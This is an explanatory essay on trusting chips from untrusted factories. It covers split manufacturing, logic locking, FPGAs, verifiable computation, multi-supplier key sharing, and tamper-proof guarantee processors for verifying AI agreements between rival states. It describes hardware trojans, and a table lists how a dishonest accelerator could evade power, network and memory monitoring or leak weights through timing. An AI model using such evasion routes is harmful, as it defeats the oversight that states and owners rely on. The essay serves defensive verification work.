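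The foundry can also use published RTL to work out roughly which gates the design needs, then look for the same pattern in the layout. Frank Imeson and colleagues, also in 2013, planned for an attacker who has the complete netlist. They moved enough wires to the upper layers that each visible gate could be any of at least *k* gates in the netlist. If *k* is 10, a foundry that wants to alter one particular gate has at best a one in ten chance of choosing correctly. It could alter all ten candidates, but the larger trojan would be easier to find. This version of split manufacturing can therefore work with an open design, but it needs many more wires between the two parts.

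An attacker can insert some trojans with little knowledge of the wiring. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan described one that stores a little electrical charge each time a chosen wire switches. If a program makes the wire switch rapidly, the charge builds up until the processor gives the program extra privileges. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) lists split manufacturing among the defences that this trojan evaded.

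Logic locking hides the design differently, by adding gates that work correctly only with a secret number. The designer loads this number after the chips come back from the factory. A simple locking gate passes a signal on unchanged if its bit of the number is right and inverts it otherwise. With 128 such gates, an attacker would have to choose among 2¹²⁸ numbers.

In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik unlocked 418 of the 441 locked circuits they tried. They assumed the attacker had the locked netlist and a working chip bought on the open market. A solver finds an input for which two candidate keys give different outputs. The attacker feeds this input to the working chip, discards every key that gives a different output from the chip's, and repeats the process until all the remaining keys behave identically. One well-chosen input can rule out an enormous number of keys. Later designs made each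 input rule out very few, but then a wrong key hardly ever changes the output, and attackers can often find and remove the locking circuit.

If the RTL is public, an attacker trying to break logic locking doesn't need a working chip, because a simulation gives the correct outputs. Flashbots points out that logic locking mainly assures designers that a foundry isn't stealing their work, and offers users little assurance. A buyer who wants an open design therefore has no good reason to ask for logic locking.

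### Circuits loaded after manufacture

The owner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) chooses its circuit after the chip arrives. The chip contains thousands of nearly identical cells, each able to implement a small piece of logic, and a network of switches to connect them. The owner compiles RTL into a configuration file that sets every cell and switch, so the factory has to make the cells without knowing what any of them will do.

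Andrew Huang chose an FPGA as the processor for Betrusted and kept it in Precursor, the handheld device that grew out of that project. On bunniestudios he describes how the owner can make a trojan miss its target by adding a random number to the source before compiling it, which makes the compiler put the same circuit in different cells. If an attacker has tampered with one cell out of 30,000, the chance that this cell will hold the bit that gives a program administrator rights is one in 30,000, and the attacker can't improve those odds by studying the published source. To be sure of hitting that bit, an attacker would have to alter a large share of the cells, which Huang expects would enlarge the chip enough for X-rays to show it.

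The owner can also inspect the configuration file. When Huang wrote in 2019, volunteers had documented enough of the format for his chip to notice if a file switched on an unfamiliar feature, even without knowing what every bit did. This makes part of the processor as easy to check as software, since anyone can compile the same source with the same random number and compare hashes.

This method needs an open design, because an owner who has only a finished configuration file can't rearrange it by recompiling. But the circuits that load and decrypt the file are fixed, so a factory knows exactly where they are. The chip's own design was also closed, and Huang still depended on the manufacturer's compiler in 2019. A known attack on the configuration file's encryption required physical access to the device for about 24 hours and 1.6 million specially chosen messages. Huang suggested gluing shut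 the port the attack needs, or keeping the key in memory that loses its contents when the battery is disconnected.

The flexibility also requires much more silicon. In 2007 Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto compared FPGAs with custom chips at 90 nanometres. Circuits built only from an FPGA's programmable cells took up about 35 times as much area as the same circuits in a custom chip, ran three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much power. Precursor's main processor runs at 100 megahertz, which is enough for passwords and text messages. An FPGA would be far too slow as an AI accelerator, but it could serve as a small device that monitors one.

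### A slow chip that checks a fast one

An owner could also use a fast chip from an untrusted foundry and check its results on a slower, trusted chip. If the trusted chip has to repeat the whole calculation, the owner gains no speed. For some calculations, though, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it.

Matrix multiplication is one of these, and AI training consists largely of it. Suppose the fast chip claims that the product of two matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. The trusted chip chooses a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

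*A(Br) = Cr*

For example, let the rows of *A* be (1, 2) and (3, 4), those of *B* (5, 6) and (7, 8), and those of *C* (19, 22) and (43, 50). If *r* is (2, 3), both sides come to (104, 236). If the fast chip had returned 51 instead of 50, the right side would be (104, 239) and the trusted chip would reject the answer. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a trillion multiplications, while the check takes 300 million. An unlucky choice of *r* can hide an error, but the owner can repeat the check with new random numbers.

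*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) presents a hardware design for a more general method. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one task.) In the system, called Zebra, a fast chip from an untrusted foundry has to prove each result to a slow chip from a trusted one. The designer first writes the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The fast chip reports the final result, and the slow chip sends it a random query about the last layer. The response leads to a query about the layer before it, and so on back to the inputs, which the slow chip already has. If the fast chip reports a wrong result, it has to keep giving false responses that are consistent with each other, and these will almost certainly contradict the inputs.

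The paper's formula puts the chance of a wrong result passing at less than one in a quadrillion for a calculation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, done with remainders after division by the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. This guarantee holds however capable the fast chip is and however the factory altered it.

Producing the proofs takes the most computation. In earlier systems it took at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself, and usually more than ten million times as much. Zebra uses a method with less overhead and relies on the difference between old and new factories. India's domestic process at the time was 800 nanometres, which the paper rates as 100 million times worse than the best available, measured by chip area multiplied by energy use.

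The team compared Zebra with a trusted 350-nanometre chip that does the whole calculation itself. Zebra also had a 350-nanometre chip for checking, paired with a 7-nanometre one for the calculation and the proof. Two kinds of calculation gained:

- **Number theoretic transform**, which has uses in signal processing and cryptography. Zebra roughly broke even at 1,024 points and did two to three times better on larger transforms.
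- **Point multiplication on an elliptic curve**, a common step in setting up encrypted connections. Zebra did about twice as well when it ran several hundred at once.

The researchers didn't manufacture the chips, so they used chip design software, simulations and a cost model to estimate energy use and the chip area needed for a given speed. In the largest transform, with 8,192 points, the slow chip used almost 99 per cent of the energy even though it did only the checking.

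Zebra had an advantage only when the two factories were more than a decade apart in technology and the calculation had tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. The method is poorly suited to programs that make many comparisons or use ordinary computer integers. Even in the successful cases, Zebra used orders of magnitude more resources than trusting the 7-nanometre chip would have.

It also needed someone to prepare the random questions in advance. At 10,000 calculations a second, a 10-terabyte hard drive of prepared data would last about a day. Several of the same researchers later called delivering a new drive every day "preposterous". Their next paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), presents a system called Giraffe and counts the work of preparation. Giraffe breaks even with about 30 copies of the same calculation running in parallel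 on different data. It still needs a large technology gap and calculations that consist mainly of additions and multiplications.

AI training is a poor fit for now, even though much of it is matrix multiplication. Accelerators round their results, so the two sides of the test above would differ slightly even on a chip without a trojan. The owner would have to accept small differences, which could hide small errors introduced by a trojan. A proof also shows only that the result is correct. The fast chip could still copy the model's weights to someone else while computing everything correctly, so Zebra's design assumes that the owner has cut that chip off from everything except the slow chip.

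The fast chip's design can stay closed because the slow chip catches wrong results no matter which circuit produced them. The owner has to trust the slow chip completely, so its design is the one worth publishing and inspecting.

### Keys shared among rival suppliers

Keys are much easier to protect from a dishonest factory than calculations are, because several chips can share a key so that none of them holds all of it. Mavroudis and colleagues built a device called Myst that works this way. Its circuit board holds 120 smart cards, the security chips used in bank cards, in 40 groups of three, and the cards in each group come from three different manufacturers. An FPGA passes messages between the cards, but the design doesn't depend on trusting the FPGA.

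Each card chooses a random secret number, and the group's key is the sum, which wraps round at a maximum like the hours on a clock. On a scale from 0 to 99, three cards might choose 41, 77 and 30, which add up to 148 and give a key of 48. An attacker who controls the first two cards knows that their numbers come to 18, but the third could be anything, so the key could still be any number from 0 to 99. To decrypt a message, each card does part of the calculation with its own number and another party combines the results, much as in joint signing of firmware. The cards never add their numbers together.

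A malicious card could still cheat while the group creates its key. Each card publishes a value calculated from its secret number, and these values together form the group's public key. If the malicious card waited for the other two values, it could choose its own so that the total matched a key it already held. Myst prevents this by making every card send a hash of its value first. The cards reveal their values only after all the hashes have arrived, so a value changed after that would not match its hash.

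Sharing a key among cards slows the system only slightly. A decryption took 119 milliseconds, less than 1 per cent longer than with a single card, because the cards work at the same time. A signature took about 517 milliseconds. With all 40 groups running, the board managed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. Creating a key with three cards took about 300 milliseconds longer than with one, but keys are rarely created.

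The key stays secret as long as one card in the group is honest. But any card can block its group by not responding, and because every group contains the same three brands, one dishonest manufacturer could stop the whole device. The operator could let any two of the three cards use the key, but then two dishonest manufacturers could steal it. Mavroudis and colleagues chose secrecy because an owner will notice when a card stops working but may never notice a stolen key. They also assume that the operator loads honest software onto all the cards.

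Myst used ordinary commercial smart cards, so it doesn't need an open chip design. A laboratory could use this method today for the keys that sign its software or encrypt its stored models. The method can't protect a model in use, because the accelerator needs the actual weights to run it.

### Three suppliers, or one

Suppose each of the three manufacturers has an independent 5 per cent chance of having tampered with its cards. The chance that all three have done so is

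*0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125*

or 0.0125 per cent, which is one in 8,000. The general formula is *pᵏ*, where *p* is the chance for one supplier and *k* is the number of suppliers. Costs rise in step with the number of suppliers, while the risk shrinks much faster.

This works only if the suppliers have nothing important in common. Suppose all three use the same design for their encryption circuit, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has planted a trojan in it. The total risk is then

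*0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101*

or about 1 per cent, which is 81 times higher than before. Going from three suppliers to ten would hardly reduce it, because the trojan would be in all ten chips. If the whole 5 per cent risk came from a foundry that all three suppliers used, three chips would be no safer than one.

Independent factories are easier to find for smart cards than for accelerators. Several smart-card manufacturers, including Infineon, NXP, Samsung and STMicroelectronics, have their own factories. For advanced chips, Wahby and colleagues counted only 13 leading foundries in five countries in 2016, and expected only four of them to reach 14 nanometres or better. Today most leading accelerators depend on TSMC, so a buyer who chose three different brands might well get chips from the same factory.

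If three manufacturers all built OpenTitan's open Earl Grey design, their chips would share its flaws. Mavroudis and colleagues say that when all the chips come from one design house, Myst protects only against tampering during manufacture. Public review makes a shared flaw less likely, but it would be safer to have three teams design separate circuits to one published specification, though paying them would cost about three times as much.

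Chips can also check one another by doing the same calculation and comparing the results. The danger then depends on how many have to agree. With the same independent 5 per cent risk for each chip, the chances are:

| Rule for three chips | Enough are tampered with to pass a false result | Enough are tampered with to block the device |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Any two decide | 0.725% | 0.725% |

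The stricter rule is much better at stopping false results, but it gives every supplier the power to shut the device down.

### A device for two rival states

Rival states can't rely on percentages like these. If the United States and China shared an AI project, each would have to assume that the other had tampered with any chip it supplied. Several 2025 papers discuss how such states could check each other's accelerators without trusting the companies that made them.

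*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing each accelerator, or several together, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small chip called a guarantee processor. The processor monitors the accelerator and signs statements about the accelerator's activity, for instance that a training run stayed below an agreed size. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, it wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. The break-in sensors work separately from the processor, so nobody can trigger them remotely.

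The guarantee processor is much smaller than the accelerator and contains few trade secrets, so it can be open even if the accelerator is closed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that states could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra and review every part together. But careful reviewers can miss a deliberate weakness in a published design. The paper mentions the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. States worried about this could design the processor together from scratch and require each side to justify every choice.

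Each bloc could also design and manufacture its own processor to a common specification, with all data passing through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed. The Chinese and American governments would then each need to trust only their own processor and the part that compares the outputs. Other countries could rely on the device if they believed that the two blocs wouldn't collude. Aarne and Petrie think the security hardware might then add 10 per cent to costs instead of 5, which they still consider acceptable.

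*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also suggests using three processors that decide by majority. That would work badly with only two blocs, since whichever one supplied two processors could always outvote the other. The third processor would have to come from a country that both blocs trusted.

When two processors must match, either side can stop the accelerators by making its own processor produce a different output. Matching also protects the outputs better than it protects secrets. If both processors handle a model's weights, a compromised one could leak them by radio or through tiny variations in its timing, without changing the output being compared. Each processor could hold only part of a signing key, as the cards in Myst do, so that neither side could copy the whole key and sign false statements alone.

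The part that compares the outputs needs the closest inspection, because both sides depend on it. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures made by different blocs. They also consider having each bloc make the enclosures for the other's accelerators, since each would want its rival's enclosures to be hard to open. They reject having each bloc make the processor for the other's accelerators, because a bloc could build in a flaw that let it restrict them.

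A state would also worry that the device was spying on it. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the same simple, open-source design on both sides, keeping the devices off the internet, and letting the inspected state limit what data leaves them. Inspectors would visit with an escort, as in nuclear arms control.

### What it could see

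The device would have to judge the accelerator mostly from outside. Petrie and Aarne list several things it could measure:

| Measurement | What it could reveal | How a dishonest accelerator could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | How hard the chip is working, and perhaps at what | Hide a small task within normal variation |
| Network traffic | How the accelerators divide up a training run | Keep the work inside one chip, or encrypt the traffic |
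| Memory contents | The structure and weights of the model | Return false contents |
| Instructions sent to the chip | The program it is supposed to run | Run something else as well |
| Performance counters | The number of calculations and memory accesses | Report false numbers |

A device plugged into a spare slot in the server might read the accelerator's memory directly, which Nvidia's hardware supports. But the request would pass through closed components that could alter the data returned, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode currently blocks such reads.

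Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on a path that the data must take. The best candidate is the network card, which connects the accelerator to other servers. Owners can often replace it with a card from a different manufacturer, so the states could add a jointly designed one without Nvidia's help. Any model weights sent from the accelerator to another building would have to go through that card.

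The card would miss some data, because accelerators in the same server or rack also communicate over separate, faster links. According to Baker and colleagues, covering all of these links would require changes to proprietary hardware, some of it in the same package as the accelerator. The states would then need the manufacturer's cooperation.

Even a guard that monitored the network perfectly wouldn't stop every leak. Suppose a trojan can hide one bit in each legitimate message by slightly changing when it is sent, and the accelerator sends a million messages a second. Leaking a terabyte of weights would take about three months, which would give the owner time to notice or to replace the model, but a 128-bit encryption key would leak in about a tenth of a millisecond. This kind of guard therefore protects large models much better than short secrets.

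Power sensors help check the total amount of work. If the accelerators use more electricity than the declared training run should need, someone may be running another. But if the estimate could be off by 5 per cent, the owner of 100,000 accelerators could hide the work of 5,000. Baker and colleagues therefore consider outside measurements best suited to agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. States could also rerun random parts of a declared training run on trusted chips, which would make false declarations harder.

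The device can't detect whether the accelerator chip is carrying out its instructions faithfully, holding a secret copy of some data or waiting for a shut-off command.

### Old enough to inspect, fast enough to be useful

For the guarantee processor, 130 nanometres is a sensible choice. Public process design kits exist at that size, so both states could publish the whole layout and compare it with the finished chip. Flashbots notes that finer processes make a chip harder for attackers to probe but also make trojans harder for inspectors to find. The Bochum team's first search missed changes only at 28 nanometres, so if the states needed more speed, 65 or 40 nanometres might be a reasonable compromise, provided the foundry let inspectors from both sides see the layout.

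A chip made on an old process would struggle to keep up with a modern network card, though. Nvidia's current cards handle up to 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, a second, so a chip running at 200 megahertz would have to process 500 bytes in every clock cycle. Checking one message in a thousand would reduce the work to half a byte per cycle, but a faster circuit would still have to receive all the traffic and choose which messages to check. If compromised, that circuit could leave out the suspicious messages, so both states would have to inspect it too, although it could be very simple.

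An FPGA is another option. Petrie and Aarne think its regular structure would make physical differences easier to spot, and the states could keep changing where on the chip they put the circuit. They would still have to check the fixed parts that load the configuration.

### Choosing devices at random

Neither state should choose alone which devices to inspect, because it could steer inspectors away from those it had altered. The states could choose together, using the same kind of commitment that Myst's cards use. Suppose there are 10,000 devices with fixed serial numbers. Each state secretly picks a number, combines it with a long random string, and publishes a hash of the result. The string prevents the other state from finding the number by trying all 10,000. Then both reveal their numbers. If they picked 7,316 and 4,905, the sum is 12,221, which wraps round to device 2,221. The choice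 is random as long as at least one state picked randomly. A state could refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the result, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 thoroughly. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices in a very large production run, this would catch at least one about 63 per cent of the time, but it would almost certainly miss an attack that altered only one device.

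This difference matters because attackers with different aims need to alter different numbers of devices. A state that wanted to train a large model secretly would need to alter many, so sampling is a serious threat to it. A spy who wanted to steal a model might need to alter only one. Random delivery would make the spy's task harder, since the altered device could go to any customer. But it might still reach the intended target by chance, or the spy might tamper with the target's device after delivery.

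Inspectors from both states should open the samples together. Flashbots points out that images of a dismantled chip don't prove which chip it was. A state that opened the samples alone could therefore alter a chip and use pictures of it to accuse the other state. The inspectors also have to confirm that the open root of trust is properly connected to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that it could be a decoy, built exactly as published but with no real control over the chip around it.

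Besides sampling, Aarne and Petrie propose placing people from each bloc in the factory, sending processors from each production line to randomly chosen testing sites, and requiring special permission before the factory's machines can make a different design. These safeguards would obstruct an attacker more than a better microscope would, because the attacker would have to get past several groups of people who distrust one another.

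Building the device into accelerators would take years. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that 3.7 to 7.9 years would pass between a manufacturer starting work and older accelerators losing their value for leading AI development. Even if Nvidia had started when they wrote in April 2025, older accelerators would have kept that value until at least about the end of 2028. Funding was also modest. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for this research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work from a programme announced in 2025.

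Network cards and power sensors could arrive sooner, because owners can add them to accelerators they already have. Two states could start testing the idea by installing a few hundred in one data centre and paying each other's engineers to try to defeat them.
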